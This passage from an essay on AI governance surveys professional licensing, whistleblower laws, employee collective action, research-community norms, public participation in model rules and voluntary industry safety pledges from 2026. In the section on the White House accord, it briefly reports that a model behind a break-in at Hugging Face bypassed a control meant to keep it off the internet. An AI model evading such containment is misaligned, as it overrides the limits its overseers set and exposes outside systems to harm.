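Doctors and lawyers have a code, but they also need a licence, which a professional body can take away. This threatens the individual, but it can also strengthen her position. If an engineer would lose her licence for approving an unsafe system, she has a reason for refusing that her manager will understand. The manager can't simply give the job to someone else, because the replacement would face the same penalty.

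Software engineers have had little interest in licensing. In 1999 the ACM opposed it, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. American engineering boards introduced a licensing examination for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most employers didn't require the licence, so few people had a reason to get one. The examination shows that voluntary licensing attracts few candidates, but not what would happen if the law reserved certain work for licence holders.

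A compulsory licence would be harder to design. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that AI development, unlike medicine, lacks a shared aim comparable to the patient's health, a long history of professional norms, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and strong ways to hold people to account. A licensing body could provide accountability, but it would have trouble examining candidates on the other three, especially when nobody yet has a reliable method for preventing some kinds of dangerous behaviour. AI teams also include statisticians, physicists, designers and contract labellers, so a general licence would either exclude useful people or mean very little.

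Licensing a single task looks more practical than licensing a whole profession. The law could require a qualified person to sign the safety evaluation before a high-risk system goes on sale, much as a licensed engineer signs the plans for a bridge. This would attach the duty to a decision somebody already makes. The signatory would also be an obvious person to blame, so she would need full access to the test results and the right to refuse to sign without losing her job.

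### Asking questions in the laboratory

A gentler approach is to try to change how researchers think while they work. Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy, developed this approach with Roop Mahajan and Carl Mitcham in a 2006 paper, and they called it midstream modulation. Upstream decisions determine which research gets funded, and downstream decisions determine how society uses and regulates the results. The midstream is the research itself, in which scientists make many small choices that outsiders never hear about.

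Fisher joined an engineering laboratory working on nanotechnology at the University of Colorado and regularly discussed the researchers' decisions with them. He asked what opportunity or problem they faced, what considerations mattered, what alternatives they had and what might follow from each. He reported that these conversations led researchers to notice options they had overlooked and sometimes to change their materials or procedures.

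A visitor to the hiring vendor might ask the engineers why "good applicant" means someone who resembles the people the company promoted. The engineers may never have discussed it, and while the model is still a prototype, it might be easy to try an alternative, such as how well recruits performed in their first year. Conversations like this need no new law and could catch some faults earlier than a test before release would.

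The method works through choices that researchers are already free to make, so it can't do much about a deadline or the decision to build the product at all. The evidence is mainly case studies by the people who ran the discussions, in laboratories that agreed to take part. An AI company could also use the method for publicity, by inviting a sympathetic philosopher and requiring her to keep what she learns secret.

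### Protecting people who speak up

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the law would have given him little protection. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the conduct that worried the signatories mostly broke no law.

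The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, closed part of this gap for developers of the most powerful models. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) sets out the employers' duties, which include telling staff about their rights in writing every year. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, send monthly updates to the person who reported and send quarterly summaries to directors. An employee who successfully sues over a violation can recover legal fees, according to a digest of the bill published by the Californian news organisation CalMatters.

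The quarterly summaries may be the most useful part. A director who has received a written warning can't later claim nobody told her, so the law gives the engineer some influence over people who have power.

But SB 53 protects fairly few people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The special protections now cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains a model and sees something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. Luskin (2025) still credits SB 53, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, with recognising that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights.

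To be protected, an employee must also believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a serious danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The act does not protect the engineer at the hiring vendor, though other laws may if the bias amounts to illegal discrimination. Even an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face would have had to find a breach of the act or argue that the break-in might lead to harm on that scale.

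New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the bill originally protected whistleblowers but that legislators removed those provisions. New Yorkers may not be worse off than Californians, because Sayidali and colleagues say that state laws mostly protect only reports of illegality but that New York is an exception.

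Illinois's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as Illinois's improvements on California's approach. Access to the Illinois attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline looks more like a real addition, since a worried employee may not trust any channel the employer runs.

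Congress could do more than any of these states. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and that courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. But on 16 September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was still asking senators to pay attention to whistleblower protections, which it ranked below binding safety standards and independent audits.

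That ranking seems right, because a protected warning achieves little if the regulator who receives it has no standard to enforce. The protection is also imperfect. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

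SB 53 shifts the burden of proof in such disputes. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This improves her chances in court, but she may still spend years in litigation without a salary, and the industry has few other large employers. It's too early to know how many more people will report because of these laws. Any increase would make faults more likely to be detected and fines a stronger deterrent, but only for faults that somebody inside the company has understood.

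### Acting together

The 2018 letter from Google's employees succeeded partly because 3,000 objectors are harder to dismiss than one. They also opposed a specific project that their own employer could stop.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work. No employer could meet that request alone, and competition discourages each company and country from slowing down by itself.

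The statement had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). A few days later it had 1,324, according to a count quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. The statement sets no speed limit or date, and the signatories don't promise to do anything differently at work. A vague request was probably easier for so many people to sign, but it is also easier for a government to accept without doing much.

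Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, which Scholz used for pollution. A laboratory that pauses alone falls behind the others, and an engineer who resigns in protest may only slow her own employer. Individual conscience doesn't solve this problem, however well the law protects it. In the letter, practitioners therefore ask for regulation at a larger scale because they can't achieve the result on their own.

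It is weaker evidence that employees can make their employers change course. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so employees who signed were hardly defying management. The request was also addressed to a third party rather than to their employers. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further, writing that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

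Five weeks after the employees asked the government to act, some legislators made a similar demand of the laboratories. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) urged them to negotiate a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify, because events were likely to move faster than government. The legislators said the framework wouldn't replace government action. They didn't mention the employees' letter, and the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced them.

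Lasting organisations may achieve more than letters. Practitioners in Germany told researchers cited by Deng and colleagues that the country's tradition of works councils, which represent employees inside a company, had helped make ethical frameworks part of normal business. Employees can raise problems through a council before they become scandals, and the council remains after press attention fades, but most American AI engineers have no equivalent.

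### Blame without power

Much of this evidence can support an argument against regulating individuals at all. If engineers notice problems but can't fix them, a personal duty punishes them for other people's decisions. It also lets the firm blame them, which is one reason to regulate only the firm.

This has already happened to someone whose job was testing AI. In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a test driver sat behind the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber had assessed the risks and supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver made a serious mistake, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a machine that usually needed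 no help, and had failed to guard against the inattention this causes.

The problem is worse because AI engineering is not a settled profession. A doctor who refuses an order can point to accepted standards of treatment and to a body that would discipline any colleague who obeyed. An AI engineer usually has only her own judgement and a code of ethics that her manager may never have read. A court would also struggle to decide what a competent engineer should have done, so personal liability might depend largely on hindsight. Careful people might then avoid safety work, where they are most likely to be blamed.

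Supporters of the multi-scalar view can reply that duties on individuals must come with protection and authority. An engineer who must report a serious fault needs a channel outside her employer's control and a remedy if the company retaliates. Someone who must approve a release needs the power to stop it. The company should stay liable in both cases, so that it gains nothing by scapegoating an employee.

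The reply is convincing, but it limits the duties that regulation can place on individuals. Most engineers don't have the authority to stop a release, and a law that gave it to all of them would be unworkable, since any one of hundreds of people could block a product. Formal duties would fall on a few senior people with clear roles, such as the person who signs the safety evaluation. For everyone else, the evidence supports rights more than duties: time and training to do the work, and protection when they report a fault or refuse to hide one.

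Under this approach, the engineer who finds that the hiring tool marks down women with career breaks would have no legal duty to repair it. She could report the problem without risking her job, and the person who signs off the next update would have to read her report and explain in writing what the vendor did about it. If that person ignored the report, the vendor would pay the fine.

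## Communities: those who build AI and those who live with it

An engineer who refuses to hide a fault is in a stronger position when other engineers agree that hiding it is wrong. Communities of practitioners can build that agreement and put pressure on members who ignore it. The applicants the hiring tool marks down are an affected community, but they can't put that kind of pressure on the vendor.

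Professional communities and affected communities need separate arguments. Members of a professional community have reputations to protect, so the main uncertainty is whether its norms are strict enough and whether members follow them. An affected community often knows about harms that engineers have missed and has a good claim to be heard, but somebody else decides whether to listen. Engineers with strong professional norms might still agree on a definition of fairness that no applicant would accept. Some people belong to both communities, and they are responsible for one of the best examples of community control of AI.

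### Refusing a paper or a grant

A research community can't enforce its rules by law, but it can withhold things its members want, such as a place at a major conference, which can establish a young researcher's career. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement about the work's possible effects on society. They also let reviewers refer troubling papers to ethics specialists. They rejected four of more than 9,400 submissions on ethical grounds.

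Four rejections could mean that the review was weak, or that authors had already dropped their worst ideas. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of the statements and found that authors varied in how specific they were about the consequences of their work. A year later the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed potential harms.

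Conference review also comes late, after the research is finished, and researchers whose paper is rejected can still put the paper and the code online. A company that chooses not to publish doesn't go through conference review at all.

Stanford University tried an earlier check, requiring researchers to discuss the social risks of their project with a review panel before they could receive a grant from its AI institute. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported on the first 41 proposals in 2021. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58 per cent said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Researchers may exaggerate the review's influence, especially when they will need another grant. Still, the panel could ask for changes while the project was only a plan.

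### Model cards and restrictive licences

Professional communities also expect members to document what they release. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short document describing what a model is for, what data it learned from, how it performed in tests and where it fails. The developers of the hiring model might note in its card that nobody had compared scores for applicants with and without career breaks, which would give an employer a reason to ask about this before buying.

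Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. About three-quarters described how the developers had trained the model, but fewer than a fifth discussed its limitations. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models tended to rise. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to write a good card, although more downloads don't mean users became more careful.

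Scoring developers publicly has had mixed results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers out of 100 on the information they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, though the 2025 scores aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had revised the criteria. A developer that discloses less than before loses little except some of its reputation.

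Responsible AI licences are meant to stop people from using a model for the wrong purpose, which a model card can't do. The developer gives the model away on condition that users avoid certain purposes, and anyone who adapts the model has to pass the conditions on. BLOOM, a language model that a large international group of volunteer researchers built on a French public supercomputer, has such a licence. For instance, the licence forbids using the model for medical advice or for fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights.

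Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that around 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences of this kind by the end of 2023. The estimate does not measure how many users comply. To enforce a licence, somebody has to notice a breach and pay for a lawsuit, which few volunteer projects can do. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists enforceability among the open problems. The licences also conflict with an older professional norm, because open-source software is usually defined as software that people may use for any purpose.

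A case from 2022 shows what a professional community can do without going to court. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained an open model on posts from a notoriously abusive message board and let bots based on it post thousands of messages there. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning him, and Hugging Face blocked downloads of the model. The letter probably discouraged others from copying him. But some people had already downloaded the model, and the open model he had started from remained available.

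### Governing AI as a commons

Garrido-Merchán goes beyond norms and licences, arguing that communities can jointly own and manage much of what AI needs: data, computing power, models, energy, and shared knowledge such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The paper assesses existing projects against Ostrom's conditions for lasting self-government.

A commons in this sense has rules and members, unlike a resource that anybody may take. Volunteers for Common Voice, a collection of speech in many languages, know what their recordings are for. LAION-5B, a list of billions of captioned images on the internet, was equally open, but most of the people in the pictures had not agreed to be included. Its makers took it down in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found that it included links to images of child sexual abuse, and published a cleaned version the following August.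 The models already trained on the old version stayed in use.

Garrido-Merchán finds that AI commons are weakest at imposing sanctions that grow with the offence. Hospitals, for example, can train a shared model without sharing patients' records if each trains it on its own records and sends the others only the resulting changes. If one hospital sends corrupted changes, the others can do little except expel it, and a group that needs every member's data will hesitate to do that.

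The paper also describes free-riding, in which rich companies make the most use of shared software and benchmarks but do the least to maintain them. A community that shares only one resource is also weak because it still depends on whoever controls the rest. For example, a cooperative could pool its members' data under excellent rules but still have to rent computers from one of a few large suppliers on that supplier's terms. The paper's ratings are one scholar's judgements on a four-point scale. The paper calls them "a map, not a measurement", so they are better for suggesting where to look than for proving that one arrangement outperforms another.

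The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable* (2025), a researcher's blog post, is more optimistic. It describes how EleutherAI, a group of volunteers with no formal membership or constitution, met on a chat server and reproduced advanced language models. At Prime Intellect, which coordinates computers around the world to train models, people vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. The post concludes that private, decentralised governance can complement state regulation or even replace it. These groups do show that strangers can build advanced AI together under their own rules. But the post offers no evidence that the rules protected outsiders from harm, which a replacement for state regulation would have to do. Voting by token holdings also gives the richest members the most power, as Garrido-Merchán warns.

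Releasing AI openly doesn't guarantee that the public benefits. Stinckwich and colleagues note that no AI system had yet met the international standard for a "digital public good", a label for open technology that serves development goals. Even open AI systems are out of reach for many people, partly because they lack the data, computers and expertise to run them.

### From consultation to veto

Most affected people will never join a project like EleutherAI. They have a say only if the builders or the authorities give them one, and "participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to having the final word. The International Association for Public Participation distinguishes five grades, which would look like this for people the hiring tool has rejected:

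| Grade | What the applicants would get |
|---|---|
| Inform | An explanation of how the software scores applications |
| Consult | A chance to comment on the vendor's draft fairness test |
| Involve | Repeated meetings, with an account of how their concerns affected the options |
| Collaborate | A share in designing the test and choosing between alternatives |
| Empower | The final decision, including the power to veto an update |

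Governments mostly use the grades near the top of this table. *Lost in Translation* (2025) used the five grades to compare public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Fewer than 1 per cent of people took part in each country, and officials did little to show that they had responded to what they heard.

Giving affected groups more power over decisions isn't always better, because if every group could veto a change to a widely used model, one could block a fix that another badly needs. A veto is easier to justify when a group wants to withhold something of its own, such as recordings of its members' voices.

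### Asking the public to write the rules

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. The developer normally writes the list, but in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere asked the public to write one.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that this kind of training couldn't fulfil, such as keeping up with the news, 275 statements remained.

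The researchers then had to decide which statements to keep. A simple majority would have let a large group outvote a small one, so they first used software to sort participants by the similarity of their opinions, which produced two groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second, with a cut-off of about 0.72. For example, if everyone in a group of 700 agreed with a statement but only 40 per cent of a group of 300 did, overall support would be 82 per cent, but the statement would fail because its score would be 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

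*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is partly unfair, because the score gives each opinion group something close to a veto. But the score doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups. If one person in ten in each group is disabled, and they all object to a statement that everyone else likes, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes.

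The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics.

Because the constitution was the only difference between the models, the experiment is good evidence that public input can change how a model behaves. It is less clear whether the model did what the public asked. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow individual principles. In its own tests, the models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. More than half of the public's principles were about what to do, such as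 "Choose the response that is most friendly".

The exercise had a smaller effect on Anthropic's products. The public's list had 95 distinct ideas, but in 2024 the company added only one principle from the exercise, on disability, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed between five and 20 prompts each and ranked four answers to every prompt. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. This may be partly because OpenAI had trained that model on human preferences. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

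After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had reasons for not simply following the participants, who judged one conversation at a time and weren't asked to consider, for instance, the possible effects of large-scale political persuasion. But OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so they couldn't say whether it had understood their views. Both exercises were careful, but they were consultations because the company kept the final decision.

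### Māori control of speech recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings of native speakers and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it asked the public to read Māori sentences aloud. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to build a speech recogniser with a reported accuracy of 86 per cent.

Te Hiku treats itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than publishing them for anyone to use. Under its licence, outsiders have to ask permission and show that their project will benefit Māori people. This is the highest grade in the table, since the community can refuse. Participation also made the system possible, because without the community's trust there would have been no recordings to train it on.

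The project follows an idea that Indigenous scholars have set out as the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, consent from each speaker isn't enough, because a language belongs to a people as well as to the individuals who speak it. Giving a community control also means deciding who speaks for it. A Māori developer who prefers open data, for example, might not feel that one broadcaster represents her.

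Te Hiku could control only its own archive. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including about 1,400 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku objected, but OpenAI hadn't needed its recordings or its permission. Whisper was also an open model, so people soon had copies that OpenAI couldn't recall. A community that wants a say over an open model therefore needs to have that say before release, when the community may not know the model exists.

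### Why involve the people affected?

Communities know things engineers don't, which is one reason to involve them. The Chicago researchers who studied gang-related tweets needed local people to tell them which apparent threats were song lyrics. In another American project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations receiving the food each helped to build a small model of their own priorities, and the models then voted on where deliveries should go. The researchers reported a fairer distribution of food, and staff discovered inconsistencies in their own earlier decisions. Evidence like this supports involving people who know a particular setting more than it supports asking the general public about matters they have never dealt with.

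Legitimacy is a separate argument for involving communities. *Collective Constitutional AI* follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in arguing that people who disagree about what a chatbot should say may still accept the result of a fair procedure. But a procedure that is fair to the whole population can still miss the people with most at stake. A group that makes up 1 per cent of Americans would have had about ten places among the study's 1,002 participants. The researchers also excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. This was sensible for the experiment, but it left out people whom AI could still harm.

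The argument from justice is that people who bear a risk shouldn't have to depend on others' goodwill, even when the results are good. This supports giving people a say in decisions about a system that could deprive them of a job or a benefit, but it is less persuasive for a system that recommends films.

Participation can also serve the organiser more than the participants. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), American office technology companies invited workers to help design their products in the 1970s and 1980s. The products improved, but the workers didn't necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) describes much participation in AI as unacknowledged work. For example, an applicants' group that spends 30 evenings helping the vendor find faults is doing the work of a paid tester. The paper also uses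 the term "participation-washing" for involvement that makes a project look good without sharing control.

Paying participants answers the complaint about labour, but people may be slower to criticise whoever pays them, so it would be better if the money came from an independent fund. Improving the design can't settle every dispute, because sometimes the affected people don't want the system at all. For example, claimants who think a welfare office shouldn't buy fraud-detection software gain little from a workshop on making it less harsh.

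Even an organisation that wants to involve people may not know when to do so. Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute told an event that long supply chains make it hard to find the points where public engagement would matter (Connected by Data, 2024). By the time an employer consults its applicants, another company may already have made the important choices.

### The European AI Alliance

In June 2018 the European Commission opened the European AI Alliance, an online forum where anyone could discuss AI policy and advise the Commission's expert group. By February 2019 it had 2,656 members. In *The European AI Alliance*, the Commission describes the forum as a "vibrant community" that contributed to some of the most important AI policies.

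The sociologist Mona Sloane joined the forum in 2018. *To make AI fair, here's what we must learn to do* (Sloane, 2022) calls it an example of participation-washing, "an unmoderated echo chamber of mostly men exchanging opinions". In Sloane's view, its members represented neither the EU's population, nor the AI industry, nor the relevant experts. This is one member's account of the early months. Lee and colleagues repeat the criticism, but they cite Sloane, so they don't add independent evidence.

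Rugani (2023), in *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance*, gives the best evidence on the other side. The European Commission collected 506 comments on the expert group's draft ethics guidelines through the Alliance. In the final version, the experts added a requirement on social and environmental wellbeing and a section on conflicts between principles, and dropped a principle that AI should "do good". Many of these changes followed suggestions in the comments. More than 350 stakeholders later helped improve the checklist that came with the guidelines.

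The Alliance gave some influence to the public, but mainly to people who were already organised. Rugani describes a membership form on which applicants had to choose an interest to represent, such as industry, academia, a trade union or a church, with no option for people whom AI had harmed. A 2020 consultation on possible AI legislation, which also used the Alliance's channels, drew 1,215 responses. Companies and business groups sent 352 of them, trade unions 22 and consumer organisations nine. Another 406 came from individuals, but the published breakdown doesn't show how many had been refused a job or a benefit by software.

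The Alliance worked reasonably well as a channel for expert comment. It failed as a channel for democratic feedback because open participation mostly attracts people who already know about it and have time to take part. Five years after the launch, *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) still recommended analysing whether the Alliance was effective.

The Commission has since replaced it with the Apply AI Alliance, which focuses on helping organisations adopt AI. Members can sign up to a catalogue of stakeholders, from which the Commission may invite them to workshops on problems such as high costs and a shortage of data. An applicant rejected by an AI system has hardly any reason to join, unlike a company that wants to use AI.

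### What law can add

Te Hiku had power because it owned an archive that others wanted. Most affected communities own nothing comparable, so any power they have must come from law.

People affected by AI first need information. *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem* (Ganesh, 2024) explains that AI often gives each person an individual result, so people harmed by the same fault don't find each other. A woman whose job application was marked down for a career break can't join a lawsuit or campaign with others in her position unless she knows that software scored her and on what basis. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, employers will have to tell applicants that they are using such software, and rejected applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in the decision.

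People affected by AI also need somewhere to complain. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken it can complain to a national authority. Ganesh would add a central public body that collects complaints about AI, publishes them and looks for patterns. One complaint proves very little, but 300 about the same vendor would justify an inspection. Such a body couldn't trace every harm, because people can adapt and share open models without telling anyone.

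Relying on individual complaints will still favour people with the time and confidence to make them, which is an argument for funding groups to act for everyone else, as under tripartism. Legislators would have to decide which groups to fund. If they choose only large national organisations, small communities may be no better off, and if they leave the choice to the regulator, it may prefer groups that don't challenge it.

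Official committees can also give such groups a voice. The AI Act created an Advisory Forum in which civil society, academia, start-ups and larger companies are supposed to have balanced representation. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that the Commission set it up only in June 2026, nine months after applications closed and too late to advise on that year's guidelines for banned and high-risk AI. Of its 174 members, 36 represent non-profit organisations. ECNL, a non-profit legal centre with a member on the forum, has an interest in more seats for groups like itself, but the delay alone shows that a legal right to be consulted is of little use without a deadline.

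The easiest improvement may be to require regulators to respond to groups affected by AI. In Britain, approved consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a whole market, and the regulator must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. Citizens Advice, a charity, made one in 2005 about the selling of payment protection insurance, and a full investigation of the market followed. A similar rule for AI would let an applicants' group send a regulator its evidence about the hiring tool and know when an answer was due. The regulator could still disagree, but it would have to explain why in public, and the group could show the reply to journalists, legislators or a court.

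## Firms, standards and audits

A regulator that receives the applicants' evidence will want to know how the vendor tested the hiring tool, and the vendor may answer with a certificate. The certificate might come from the vendor's own ethics team, an auditor the vendor hired, or a government-licensed inspection company. The regulator has more reason to believe a certificate when outsiders had more control over the test. Most of the promises AI companies made in late 2026 left that control largely with the companies.

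### Internal review

A company's own reviewers can read every document and test a model long before anyone outside knows it exists, but managers can overrule them. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board of outside experts advising it on AI ethics. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board's members could take the dispute to the public, which employees on an internal committee often can't do.

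OpenAI's staff had less success. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI did not heed staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In both cases people inside the process warned the company beforehand but had no power to make it act.

### Three pledges from late 2026

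Companies can also make joint commitments, which eases their fear of falling behind less careful rivals. AI companies made or planned three such commitments between September and December 2026.

| | What it promises | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (29 September) | Controls on dangerous models, with internal and external checks | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and a committee of its board | No stated penalty |
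| Planned standards body (announced in September) | Tests of the most powerful models before release | The new body, paid for mostly by industry | No announced penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles (4 December) | Ten general principles, such as human accountability | No named checker | No penalty |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies are supposed to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. These controls apply during training as well as after release, so they cover more of the life-cycle than a check before sale would.

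The signatories state that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the measures, and that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a control meant to keep it off the internet.

The accord had no dates until 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the hiring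 deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before anyone had examined a model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the later deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. A broken pledge could still have legal consequences in some cases. For example, if a company falsely told customers that an auditor had approved its controls, consumer protection agencies could treat the statement as deceptive.

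In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions open. The accord does make some progress, because from January journalists and legislators can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have to explain why.

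On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before the public could use them. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the testers would need expensive computers and highly paid staff.

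The model for an AI body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to the National Association of Securities Dealers. FINRA is a private body, but its power comes from law. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a broker it expels can't carry on that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI body founded by agreement would lack this legal basis, and a member that disliked a test result could leave.

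The Dumfries House Principles are the vaguest of the three. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, arranged the confidential talks that followed. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), from Ghana's New Statesman, lists all the published headings. They include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable", and a company could agree with both without changing anything.

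LaCasse considers it unclear whether the principles bind anyone, but Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. It also describes the companies' staff as contributors, whereas some news reports call the companies signatories. In the same announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, says engineers must make clear who is accountable at each stage, from design to decommissioning. This would be a useful rule if adopted. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics can quote the principles back at the companies later, which may be the principles' main use for now.

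### Did companies keep earlier promises?

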